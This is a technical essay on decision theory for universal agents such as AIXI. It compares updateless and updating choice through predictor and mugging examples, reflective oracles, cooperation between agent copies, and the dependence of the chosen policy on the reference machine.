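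An agent that foresees its own changes of mind can reduce the resulting loss. In another of the paper's examples, by the agent's initial weights, a safe option is worth 8 and a risky one is worth 9 if the agent later sticks to its plan and 5 if it doesn't. An updating agent's weights will have changed enough by the second step that it won't stick to the plan. If it doesn't foresee this, it takes the risky option and gets 5; if it does, it takes the safe option and gets 8. An updateless agent ranks whole policies by the initial weights and follows the best one, so it gets 9. Updateless choice has an advantage here even without a predictor, because the agent's later preferences don't affect what it does.

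Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss from inconsistency by adding up the changes in the weights from step to step, so small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a geometric discount rate, do little harm.

### Ties and histories the agent never reaches

Even when all these conditions hold, the two agents can have different policies, because if two actions have the same value after some history, each agent may choose either one. In the two-world example, the actions tie without the signal if the prior probability of A is 8/9.

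A policy's ex ante value also doesn't depend on what the policy does in histories it never reaches. Every finite sequence of percepts has positive probability under a universal mixture, so the agent can rule out a history only by its own actions. If the best policy goes left at the first step, its instructions for what to do after going right don't affect its ex ante value. Leike and Hutter define AIXI more strictly, as a policy that does as well as possible from every history, including those it would never reach. An AIXI policy is therefore optimal ex ante, but a policy can be optimal ex ante without meeting their definition.

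### Is AIXI already updateless?

This question came up in a discussion of BoMAI, an agent that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. BoMAI interacts with a human operator in a sealed room and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. When Michael Cohen presented an early version online, cousin_it asked whether the agent in episode 117 might bargain with its counterparts in episodes 116 and 118 by reasoning about what they would do. Cohen replied that BoMAI follows causal decision theory.

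Wei Dai suggested that BoMAI was nevertheless updateless within an episode, since it finds the best policy at the beginning and uses it throughout. Dai added that the operator could therefore enter a single total reward instead of one at every step.

Cohen agreed that "updateless" was a reasonable word for this, but thought Dai usually meant something different by it. An updateless decision theorist allows for the possibility that another agent will simulate it and respond to the policy it chooses. BoMAI assumes that its policy affects the world only through its actions. Under that assumption, Cohen argued, planning everything at the start and planning as you go are isomorphic, because the initial plan already contains the calculation the agent would later do in each situation. Cohen tentatively concluded that causal decision theory would then be reflectively stable, meaning that an agent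 using it would have no reason to replace it with another theory.

The proof supports Cohen's claim about the isomorphism, provided the other conditions hold. If a real predictor is present but nothing in AIXI's model responds to the policy itself, AIXI's two ways of planning will still agree, but both will omit the effect an updateless agent would consider.

### Agents without memory

The proof also assumes that the agent remembers its history, so it can choose separately at each history. If two situations look the same to the agent, its policy must give the same instruction in both, and the proof can no longer swap the maximum and the sum.

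Jessica Taylor studies this case in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. The agent moves through a series of states and chooses each action, possibly at random, based only on its current observation. Several states can produce the same observation, so the agent needs to estimate which state it is in before it acts. Taylor uses the self-indication assumption (SIA) for this, which here weights each state by how often the agent should expect to visit it.

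Let $F_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected utility of taking action $a$ in $s$ once and following $\pi$ from then on. A policy ratifies itself locally if every action it might take on observation $o$ maximises

$$\sum_{s\,:\,\text{agent sees }o}F_\pi(s)\,Q_\pi(s,a).$$

An agent that uses causal decision theory, and assumes it will follow $\pi$ on every other occasion, then has no reason to depart from $\pi$ now.

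Taylor proves that every policy with the highest ex ante value passes this test. Suppose that on seeing $o$ the agent shifts a small probability $\varepsilon$ from action $b$ to action $a$. To a first approximation, its ex ante value changes by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{s\,:\,\text{agent sees }o}F_\pi(s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,a)-Q_\pi(s,b)\big].$$

If $a$ scores higher than $b$ in the test, this change is positive, so the original policy was not the best one.

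The converse is false. Consider a forgetful driver who passes two identical exits and can't tell which one is ahead. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the ex ante value is

$$(1-p)\cdot 1+p(1-p)\cdot 0+p^2\cdot 2=1-p+2p^2.$$

The best policy is to always continue, which is worth 2. But always exiting also passes the test, because a driver who always exits must be at the first exit, where leaving is worth 1. Continuing once would lead to the second exit, where the driver would leave and get 0.

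Continuing with probability 1/4 also passes, although its expected payoff of 0.875 is the lowest of any policy. Under this policy, the driver visits the first exit once and the second 1/4 times on average. Exiting scores 1 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 1, and continuing scores 1 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1, so the two actions look equally good.

Taylor compares such policies to poor equilibria in games whose players share a goal, where no player can improve the result by changing only their own action. An updateless agent compares whole policies, so it can change what it does at both exits at once.

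Giving the driver a memory doesn't remove the problem if the test stays the same. A driver who can tell the exits apart might still plan to leave at both. The driver never reaches the second exit, so the test doesn't check the bad instruction there, but that instruction makes continuing at the first exit look worthless. AIXI avoids this problem because its search assumes the best possible action at every later step, regardless of its current policy, so it would find that continuing twice is worth 2.

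A comment under Taylor's post examines evidential decision theory in the same setting, with a different rule for weighting the states. An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence of what it does every time it makes the same observation. The forgetful driver's observation is always the same, so an evidential driver maximises the ex ante value directly and continues. When there are several different observations, an evidential agent can also settle on a suboptimal policy.

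Other commenters pointed out that economists had found versions of Taylor's result in 1997. Among them were Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in the paper that introduced the forgetful driver. Cooper and colleagues extend Taylor's result to worlds where other parts of the environment depend on the agent's policy. If that dependence is differentiable, they can always find beliefs about the agent's location under which causal decision theory ratifies the best policy. If it is discontinuous, they show that in some cases no reasonable theory of such beliefs gives this result.

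## How predictors and copies separate the two kinds of choice

Updateless and updating agents agree as long as the world responds only to the actions they take. A single predictor can make them disagree. In the two-world example, A has probability 0.6 and B has probability 0.4. The signal appears with probability 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, and the agent gets 1 for choosing x in A or y in B. Now suppose B contains a predictor that, when no signal appears, works out what the agent's policy would choose after the signal and gives the agent 10 more if that choice is y.

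The prior probability of being in B without a signal is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The predictor therefore adds 3.2 to the ex ante value of every policy that chooses y after the signal.

| After the signal | Without the signal | Value from the original problem | Value from the predictor | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | y | 0.40 | 3.20 | 3.60 |
| y | x | 0.14 | 3.20 | 3.34 |
| x | y | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
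| x | x | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The updateless agent always chooses y. An updating agent that sees the signal raises its probability of A to about 0.871. The predictor pays only when there is no signal, so the agent expects no payment and values x at 0.871 and y at 0.129. It therefore chooses x. If it sees no signal, it chooses y, but the predictor foresees that it would have chosen x after the signal and pays nothing. The updating agent's policy is worth 0.86 by its own prior, and before the problem began, it would have given up as much as 2.74 to bind itself to y.

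The proof that the two agents agree assumed that changing an instruction at one history does not affect the value of any other history. That assumption fails here, because switching from x to y after the signal loses 0.54 − 0.08 = 0.46 in the histories with a signal but gains 3.2 in the histories without one. Any payment above about 1.44 would change the updateless agent's choice. With a payment of 10, the predictor would need to be right only a little over 57 percent of the time to change it.

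The updateless agent's choice still depends on the prior. Suppose A and B are the only two worlds and their weights come from description length. If B takes three more bits to describe than A, its probability is 1/9 and the updateless agent chooses y after the signal. If B takes four more bits, its probability is 1/17 and the updateless agent chooses x. An updating agent chooses x in both cases.

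### Why AIXI's environments leave the predictor out

The environments in AIXI's mixture respond only to the actions the agent has taken. Two policies can both choose y without the signal but differ in what they would do after it. If no signal appears, both produce the same history, so every environment in the mixture gives them the same expected reward. But the predictor gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. No environment of this type can do that, however long its program, so adding more of them to the mixture doesn't help.

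AIXI could handle a repeated version of the problem. If it faced the problem every day, and the predictor looked up what it did the last time the signal appeared, the payment would depend on recorded actions, so AIXI could learn that choosing y leads to a payment later. This is an ordinary reputation effect, which Nesov excluded from counterfactual mugging.

An environment's program could also contain a copy of one particular policy and base rewards on what the copy would do. But the copy is part of the environment, so its behaviour stays fixed while AIXI compares its own options.

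To represent the predictor, we need policy-dependent environments, which take the agent's whole policy as an extra input:

$$\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t;\pi).$$

The updateless agent would then maximise $\sum_\nu w(\nu)V^{\pi}_{\nu(\pi)}$, where $\nu(\pi)$ is the environment that results when the agent adopts $\pi$. In AIXI's framework, this is the counterpart of Dai's world programs that call the agent's algorithm. Most formal work instead includes the agent's actions among the things its model predicts, so an action can be evidence about the rest of the world.

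### Sequential evidential and causal choice

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, add a hidden state $s$ that can influence both what the agent does and what it observes. Their model $\mu$ gives probabilities to all three:

$$\mu(s,h_{<t})=\mu(s)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}\mu(a_i\mid s,h_{<i})\,\mu(e_i\mid s,h_{<i}a_i).$$

AIXI's environments have no factor like $\mu(a_i\mid s,h_{<i})$, which lets the agent's actions carry information about $s$. The agent takes a single model $\mu$ as given and is uncertain about the hidden state, so there is no universal prior here. It can estimate the hidden state in three ways before it predicts the next percept:

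- An action-evidential agent uses $\mu(s\mid h_{<t}a_t)$, which treats the action it is considering as evidence.
- A policy-evidential agent uses $\mu(s\mid h_{<t},\pi)$, which treats everything it would do for the rest of its life as evidence.
- A causal agent uses $\mu(s\mid h_{<t})$, which counts its past actions as evidence but not the one it is considering.

Newcomb's problem shows the difference. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a second box that holds 1,000 dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the opaque box is full half the time and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Either kind of evidential agent expects 990,000 dollars from taking one box and 11,000 from taking both. A causal agent holds the chance that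 the box is full at one half whatever it does, so it expects 500,000 dollars from taking one box and 501,000 from taking both, and it takes both.

If the causal agent can act before the prediction, it will pay to commit to taking one box. In one variant, it pays 300,000 dollars for a contract that fines it 2,000 dollars for taking both boxes. The evidential agents don't need the contract because they take one box anyway.

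A policy-evidential agent evaluates whole policies, but it isn't updateless, because it first conditions on the history so far. Everitt and colleagues also require a policy to choose the best action at every history, judged from that history. They use this requirement to rule out a plan in which an agent tries to make rain less likely by resolving to do something very improbable if it rains. Once it is raining, the improbable action is usually not the best one, so the plan fails the requirement, as does choosing y after the signal.

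Both evidential agents also have a problem when they can look inside the opaque box first. They would take both boxes once they knew what was in it, so they avoid looking. According to Everitt and colleagues, the winning behaviour is to be indifferent to looking and take one box. An updateless agent can do this because it can decide in advance to take one box whatever it sees.

Treating a policy as evidence can also mislead. In another example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent has a 50 percent chance of being infected. Infection would lower its utility by 10, and seeing a doctor, who can cure it, would lower its utility by 4. The causal and action-evidential agents see the doctor. The policy-evidential agent stays at home because it takes its policy of not petting kittens as evidence that it is healthy, even though that policy has no effect on the parasite. An updateless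 agent has to distinguish a predictor that responds to its policy from a parasite that is merely correlated with it, and conditional probabilities alone don't make that distinction.

The causal rule does make such a distinction, but its results depend on which uncertainty the modeller puts in the hidden state and which in the randomness of the percepts. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for making that choice. They add that no one had yet explicitly formalised updateless decision theory.

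### Reflective oracles

In these examples, somebody gives the agent a small, hand-written model. A universal agent would need a class of worlds that includes other agents like itself, and AIXI's class does not. An algorithm can approximate AIXI's mixture from below, but not AIXI's own policy, so a world containing a second AIXI lies outside the class. Game theorists say that such a player's prior lacks a "grain of truth", because it gives no weight to what the other players actually do. Adding the missing policy to the class changes the mixture. This can change the best policy, and the new one may also be missing from the class.

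Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around this in 2015, with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Each question specifies a program, an input, an output symbol and a probability $p$. The oracle answers yes if the program prints that symbol on that input with a probability greater than $p$, and no if the probability is less than $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

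The random answers prevent a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be α or β, then print the symbol the oracle did not name. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, the program prints each symbol half the time. Its probability of printing α is then exactly at the threshold, where the rules allow a random answer. When a program might run forever without printing anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs.

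*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses reflective oracles to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, as well as the best strategies of Bayesian players whose priors range over the class. In a repeated game whose rules they know, these players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing only their own strategy.

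When the players don't know the game, the result holds for players who use Thompson sampling. Each player repeatedly draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and so are the strategies that use them.

These players can reason about opponents as powerful as themselves, but they still treat one another's strategies as given. Each player's prior covers the game and the other players' strategies, and Wyeth and colleagues show that the environment a player faces does not depend on that player's own strategy. The equality proof therefore applies, so a Bayesian player gains nothing by choosing its whole strategy in advance.

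A world program could now query the oracle about what the agent does after the signal. Because the answer would be a fixed fact about that world, x would be the better action. The predictor would expect x and the agent would choose it, so the outcome is consistent, but the agent would not receive the 10. Two copies playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma would defect for the same reason.

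### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study what happens if Solomonoff's prior covers the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as though one program produced both. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI. When it considers an action, it adjusts its weights as if it had already seen itself take it:

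$$w_i(h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

Here $\xi_U$ is the universal mixture over joint sequences and $\nu_i$ is one of the hypotheses in it. Hypotheses that gave the action high probability gain weight, whereas in AIXI only percepts change the weights. Joint AIXI is therefore a kind of action-evidential agent with a universal prior. It plans ahead, but it doesn't treat its intended later actions as evidence about the next percept.

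This agent can lose a guarantee that AIXI has. Suppose an environment returns each action, 0 or 1, as the next percept. AIXI's mixture dominates this environment, so the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct percepts never drops below a fixed positive number, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for the joint mixture, some infinite sequence of actions makes this probability fall to zero. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's, and the usual proof that the agent learns its environment no longer works.

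The result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. No program can generate the sequence of actions that causes the problem, but joint AIXI's own policy may not be computable either, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose those actions. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to one removes the problem for deterministic environments that never stop. Whether rescaling also works for random environments is an open question.

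Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps two separate mixtures, one over environments and one over its own possible policies. It chooses only its next action and uses the mixture over policies to predict what it will do afterwards. It updates its beliefs about its policy when it acts, but doesn't treat its actions as evidence about the environment, so it can't infer what a copy will do from its own choice. Catt and colleagues assumed a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own but didn't construct one. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a class using reflective oracles.

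Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines these ideas in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. Its prior covers joint sequences of actions and percepts generated by programs that can consult a reflective oracle. The agent picks the next action with the highest expected total reward, conditional on that action, and predicts its own later actions along with its percepts.

Predicting its own actions is useful to an agent that can't always control them. For example, a robot cleaning up after a nuclear accident might have its decisions scrambled by radiation in some rooms. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly once inside. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it won't follow that plan.

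However, an agent that merely predicts its later actions may distrust itself for no good reason. Suppose that swimming to another island is worth 1, staying put is worth 0.8 and drowning is worth 0. Once in the water, the agent would certainly choose to swim. But if it has never jumped in and gives itself only a 70 percent chance of swimming, it expects jumping in to be worth 0.7, so it stays put and never learns that it would have swum.

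Wyeth tried to prove that an agent almost certain to keep following its own rule would be nearly optimal. The post now marks this theorem as broken. The proof did not account for the fact that the agent can underestimate actions it doesn't expect to take, and Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Wyeth has not yet studied how the agent plays against copies of itself.

None of these agents is updateless, because each conditions on its history before evaluating its next action. In the predictor example, the payment is made in a history without a signal, so an agent that has seen the signal gives that history probability zero. The agent might still choose y if it regarded that choice as strong evidence of being in B, but the predictor's payment would not affect its decision.

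### Cooperation between copies

An agent's action can be evidence about what a copy of it does in the same history. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on this. The theory's prior ranges over "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts and may contain other agents. The agent chooses by the action-evidential rule and updates its beliefs on its actions and percepts.

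A simplicity prior makes copies quite plausible. If a policy takes 500 bits to describe, describing two unrelated policies of that length takes about 1,000 bits, while describing two identical ones takes little more than 500. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

They work through a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents care only about the current round. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the other player is a copy, and $q$ the chance that an unrelated player cooperates. A copy always does the same as the agent, so cooperating is worth

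$$2p+2(1-p)q,$$

and defecting is worth

$$p+(1-p)(1+2q).$$

The difference is $2p-1$. The agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

The agents begin with a prior probability $\alpha$ that they are copies. Copies always match, and unrelated players match only by chance. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in each of the first $k$ rounds against someone who does the same. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection,

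$$p=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m_k}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $m_k$ halves in each of the first few rounds. Then $p$ rises to 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If $\alpha$ is too small compared with the prior probability of defecting forever, $p$ never reaches one half and the agents never cooperate.

Two AIXI-like players that treat each other's strategies as given would defect in every round. The new agents do better, but they do so by updating. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, they start by defecting and cooperate only after a run of matching moves.

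Once these agents settle on cooperation, defecting has probability zero, so they can't use Bayes' rule to evaluate it. To define an equilibrium among players who all know one another's policies, Meulemans and colleagues add an external distribution, which nature or a designer has to supply, over how the policies could vary together. If the distribution allows only matching policies, a player who defects should expect mutual defection, which is worth 1 instead of 2, so cooperation is stable. If the distribution has the other player nearly always cooperating regardless, defecting is worth almost 3 and cooperation is not stable.

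Meulemans and colleagues leave out policy-evidential choice and functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless choice, because both are hard to formalise in their setting.

### What an updateless universal agent would still need

In the updateless version of AIXI, where world programs can query the agent's policy at any history, the predictor becomes a short program. But fully defining this agent raises several problems that AIXI does not have.

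There may be no best policy. In AIXI's framework, discounting makes what a policy does far in the future matter little to its value. But a program that can look up the policy could give reward at the first step for something the agent would do at step one million. For example, a program could search through the histories in order for one where the policy chooses x. If it finds the first at position $n$, it gives a reward of $1-1/n$, and if it never finds one, it gives no reward. For any policy that gets a reward, another gets a larger one. The definition would have to allow any policy whose value is within some small margin of the supremum.

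It would also have to specify which parts of a world depend on the policy. One program might contain a twin that looks up whatever policy the agent adopts. Another might contain a twin whose behaviour is written out in full and happens to match. Both predict the same observations, but changing the policy changes the twin only in the first. The first program is usually much shorter because it doesn't spell out the twin's behaviour, so a simplicity prior would favour it. The same shortcut could make a program treat a parasite as depending on the agent's policy when the two only share a cause. Observations can't correct this mistake if the mistaken and correct programs predict them equally well.

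If a world contains several copies of the agent, the definition must also specify whose rewards count. This question doesn't arise for AIXI, which has a single stream of rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to a copy that counts only its own reward, but 4 to a copy that counts both players' rewards.

Finally, the worlds may contain other updateless agents. Reflective oracles give consistent answers about what other players will do when each player takes the others' strategies as given. But an updateless player also has to know what the others would do if its own policy were different, and each of the others has to know the same for its own policy. A reflective oracle describes how programs actually behave, so someone would still have to specify how the other players' behavior would change if one player's policy were different.

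## How the choice of reference machine changes the chosen policy

A complete definition of the updateless universal agent would still leave the reference machine to be chosen. The machine determines the length of every program and so the weight of every world. Forecasters have good reason not to worry much about this choice, but that reason depends on updating.

### The invariance theorem

The fixed prefix that makes one universal machine imitate another acts as a translator. Let $K_U(U')$ be the length of the shortest translator that makes machine $U$ imitate machine $U'$. Then for every string $s$,

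$$K_U(s)\ \le\ K_U(U')+K_{U'}(s).$$

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* proves this by putting the translator in front of the shortest program that prints $s$ on $U'$, the same step as in the proof of domination. The argument also works with the machines exchanged, so the complexities of any string on the two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, where $c$ is the length of the longer translator and is the same for every string. This result is the invariance theorem.

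The prior weight is about $2^{-K}$, so a difference of $c$ bits in description length can change a weight by a factor of $2^c$. Ten bits can change it by a factor of 1,024, and 100 bits by more than $10^{30}$. If $c$ is 500, the difference is a tiny fraction of a 1,000,000-bit description, but it can still change the weight by a factor of $2^{500}$.

For Solomonoff's $M$, the theorem implies that the probabilities two machines give any string differ by at most a fixed factor, which doesn't depend on the string. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, call this surprisingly strong and contrast it with two nearly identical coins. If one coin is fair and the other lands heads 51 percent of the time, a run of $n$ heads is $1.02^n$ times as likely with the second coin as with the first. This ratio is about 400 million after 1,000 tosses, and it grows without limit as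 $n$ increases.

### What a forecaster loses

Suppose a forecaster's penalty for each prediction is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what happened. These penalties add up to $-\log_2 M(x)$ for the whole sequence $x$. With $c$ now standing for the length of the translator from $U$ to $U'$,

$$-\log_2 M_U(x)\ \le\ -\log_2 M_{U'}(x)+c.$$

Using $U$ instead of $U'$ therefore adds at most $c$ bits to the total log loss over all predictions. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) derives the same kind of bound for a universal machine relative to any other machine. If $c$ is 7, the average increase over 1,000 predictions is at most 0.007 bits, and Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error rises by no more than about 2.4.

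*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) includes a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman that shows how the errors end. One hypothesis is that all emeralds are green. Another is that emeralds found until 2020 are green and later ones are blue. The second seems more complicated, but it may be shorter to state in a language with a single word for "green until 2020 and blue afterwards". A forecaster using that language might expect blue emeralds in 2021, but the first green one found that year would refute the hypothesis for good. Hypotheses with later switching dates could cause more mistakes, but the bound limits the total error.

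*Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) makes the general point that with enough data, the likelihoods outweigh differences between priors. This holds for the exact universal prior, but computable approximations to it do not always converge to each other.

### A mugging between two programs

Now replace Omega's coin with uncertainty about which of two programs is the real world. In world A, someone asks the agent for 100 dollars. In world B, a predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars if it would hand over the money in A. If the weights of the worlds are $w_A$ and $w_B$, paying has the higher ex ante value when

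$$10{,}000\,w_B>100\,w_A,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad K(B)-K(A)<\log_2 100\approx 6.64.$$

The agent pays only if B's weight is more than one hundredth of A's, which means B's description is less than about 6.6 bits longer than A's.

Suppose the gap is 3 bits on machine $U$ and 10 bits on machine $U'$. Suppose also that the agent's observations when it is asked for the money have probability 1 in A but only $2^{-20}$ in B, which is 20 bits of evidence for A. The table gives the dollar value of paying, divided by A's weight. For the updating agent, the calculation weights the prize in B by B's probability after the update, which is a generous assumption in favor of paying.

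| Reference machine | Extra bits for B | Updateless agent | Agent that updates on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | 3 | +1,150.00 | −99.999 |
| $U'$ | 10 | −90.23 | −100.000 |

An updateless agent pays if its designers used $U$ and refuses if they used $U'$. The evidence doesn't change this, because the predictor in B responds to what the agent would do on seeing that evidence in A. The updating agent refuses with either machine. It would pay only if the machine made B at least 13.4 bits simpler than A, and more evidence would raise that figure.

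Seven bits is the length of one character in ASCII, the basic code for plain text. A translator between two ordinary programming languages is far longer. Changing the machine can lengthen B's program and shorten A's at the same time, so the gap between them can move by as much as

$$K_U(U')+K_{U'}(U).$$

This is only a maximum. If A and B share most of their code, a new machine may change both lengths by nearly the same amount, so the gap barely changes. But the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee this, and even translators of four bits in each direction would allow a shift of 7.

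If the prize is $G$ and the payment is $L$, the agent pays when the gap is below $\log_2(G/L)$, so the threshold grows only logarithmically with the prize. With a payment of 100 dollars, raising the prize from 10,000 dollars to 10 million raises the threshold from 6.6 bits to 16.6. A reference machine that adds ten bits to the gap cancels this increase.

The disagreement can also grow without limit, unlike a forecaster's extra penalty. Suppose the agent in A receives the same request every day, and each request has its own prize in B. By $U$'s weights, an agent built on $U'$ loses another 1,150 dollars per unit of A's weight each time it refuses. Without discounting, 1,000 refusals cost 1,000 times as much as one. The agent has no reason to stop refusing, because refusing is the best policy under its own prior.

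The invariance theorem does provide one guarantee for whole policies if utilities are never negative. Moving from one machine to the other shrinks each world's weight by at most a factor of $2$ to the power of a translator's length. The policy that is best on $U'$ must therefore achieve at least

$$2^{-K_U(U')-K_{U'}(U)}$$

of the highest ex ante value possible on $U$. If the two translators add up to 7 bits, this is less than one percent. If they add up to 100 bits, it is less than one part in $10^{30}$.

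AIXI also lacks a forecaster's full protection against a bad prior, because it may never try the actions that would correct that prior. But it revises its beliefs about what it sees, which is enough to protect it in the mugging.

### Chance inside a single world

The choice of machine matters much less for the coin in Nesov's original story, provided one program describes the world and leaves the coin to chance. If that program has weight $w$, paying is worth $4{,}950\,w$. Another machine may change $w$, but the value stays positive, so the agent still pays.

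Another program might describe a similar world in which the coin always lands tails, so that paying only loses money. The agent would then refuse to pay if the rigged world had more than 49.5 times the weight of the fair one, which requires its program to be over 5.6 bits shorter. That would be unusual, since the rigged program normally has to specify the outcome as well as everything else. The policy is more sensitive to the choice of machine with Nesov's deterministic coin, because the heads and tails worlds come from different programs, whose relative weights depend on the machine.

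### The search for a natural machine

One solution would be to find a machine that everyone has reason to use. Hutter calls identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. One could list several desirable properties and check that some machine has them all or, more ambitiously, find the single best machine.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless describes AIXI as "essentially uniquely defined" once one has chosen the possible actions and percepts, a lifetime and any "reasonable" machine. But two machines can both seem reasonable and still disagree by 7 bits about A and B, so for an updateless agent the definition is not unique in any useful sense.

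Müller tried to derive weights for the machines themselves, on the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate and should therefore get little weight. For example, a string of a million random bits has a probability of roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on an ordinary universal machine. A second machine could print the whole string when it reads a 0 and imitate the ordinary machine when it reads a 1. This machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability of at least one half. It can imitate the ordinary machine after reading one bit, whereas the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it.

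Müller considers a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one bit, and its behavior on the remaining input defines a new machine. The walk moves to that machine if it is universal. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, the walk moves to either with equal probability. If the walk visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, those frequencies could serve as weights that don't depend on the starting machine.

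The walk has no such frequencies. Müller proves this by constructing an endless chain of universal machines $M_1,M_2,M_3$ and so on. Machine $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. The probability of moving along the chain is $1-2^{-i}$, which approaches one quickly, so the probability of staying on it forever is

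$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-i}\right)\approx 0.289.$$

A walk that starts at $M_1$ therefore has a substantial chance of never returning. This makes the process transient, so the long-run probability of being at any particular machine is zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

Stable frequencies exist for some restricted sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to a chosen universal machine whenever a chosen short string appears in its input, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But the weights depend on the choice of string and machine, so the problem of choosing a reference machine remains in another form.

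Müller also proves that no restricted set can be the only natural one. Applying any computable renaming of the outputs to every machine in the set produces a new set that also has stable frequencies, with the same numbers attached to different names. Similarly, physicists describing the state of a gas can list the particles' positions before their velocities or after them, and the two encodings may give the same state different complexities. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail because each will face this ambiguity, but does not prove this for every conceivable method.

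In the mugging, renaming the two worlds can reverse the agent's choice. If B is 10 bits more complex than A on one universal machine, exchanging the worlds' names in its output gives another universal machine on which A is 10 bits more complex than B. An updateless agent refuses to pay if its prior comes from the original machine, but pays if it comes from the new one.

One might object that this exchange is contrived, since a machine needs extra instructions to swap two particular worlds. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* considers a requirement that would count against such machines, that an acceptable machine and a reference machine should have short translators in both directions. This limits how much bias a machine can introduce, but the paper points out that the reference machine must still be chosen.

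The requirement is still useful when one world is much simpler than the other. If B is 1,000 bits more complex than A on the reference machine, and the two translators total 300 bits, then B is at least 700 bits more complex on any acceptable machine, and the chosen policy is to refuse on all of them. If the gap were 3 bits, the translators would have to total less than 3.6 bits to guarantee the same decision.

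Averaging over machines doesn't avoid the choice either. Young shows that mixing the priors from all universal machines, with positive weights that an algorithm can approach from below, gives the ordinary Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. Conversely, every Solomonoff prior is a mixture of this kind. Choosing weights for the machines is therefore another way of choosing a machine. If A has the same weight on $U$ and $U'$, an agent that mixes those two priors pays when $U$ gets more than about 7 percent of the total, so whoever sets the weights decides whether the agent pays.

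In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is defined, without reference to a programming language, as the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it. A device of volume $v$ gets a prior weight proportional to $e^{-\lambda v}$, where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weights fall as devices get larger.

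But $\lambda$ can affect the agent's choice in much the same way as a programming language. If we count only the smallest device that can emit a description of each world, the agent pays when

$$\lambda\,(v_B-v_A)<\ln 100\approx 4.6.$$

Halving $\lambda$ doubles the extra volume that B can have before the agent refuses. Özkural regards 1 as the unbiased value of $\lambda$ but says that physical reasons may favour a smaller one. The value also depends on the unit of volume. Özkural prefers Planck units, the natural units of fundamental physics. Özkural suggests six other measures, based on the energy or action needed to run the device, build it, or do both. Different measures might rank A and B differently.

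An updateless agent faces a further difficulty. People learned the laws of physics by observing this universe, so a prior that measures other worlds by what it takes to describe them in this universe already contains some of that evidence. It may give little weight to worlds with different laws, including ones where a predictor would have paid. Özkural also grants that science has not yet completely described computation at the universe's lowest level, so nobody can fully specify this machine.

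McQueen and Müller discuss Algorithmic Idealism, a theory that uses Solomonoff's probabilities to predict what an observer will experience next. Because these probabilities depend on the reference machine, the theory includes only predictions that hold on every universal machine. These predictions are mainly about observers whose current state contains a lot of information. An agent in A may have such a state, with a long record of its past, but an updateless agent doesn't condition its weights on that record. If it accepted only recommendations that hold on every universal machine, it would have no recommendation for the mugging.

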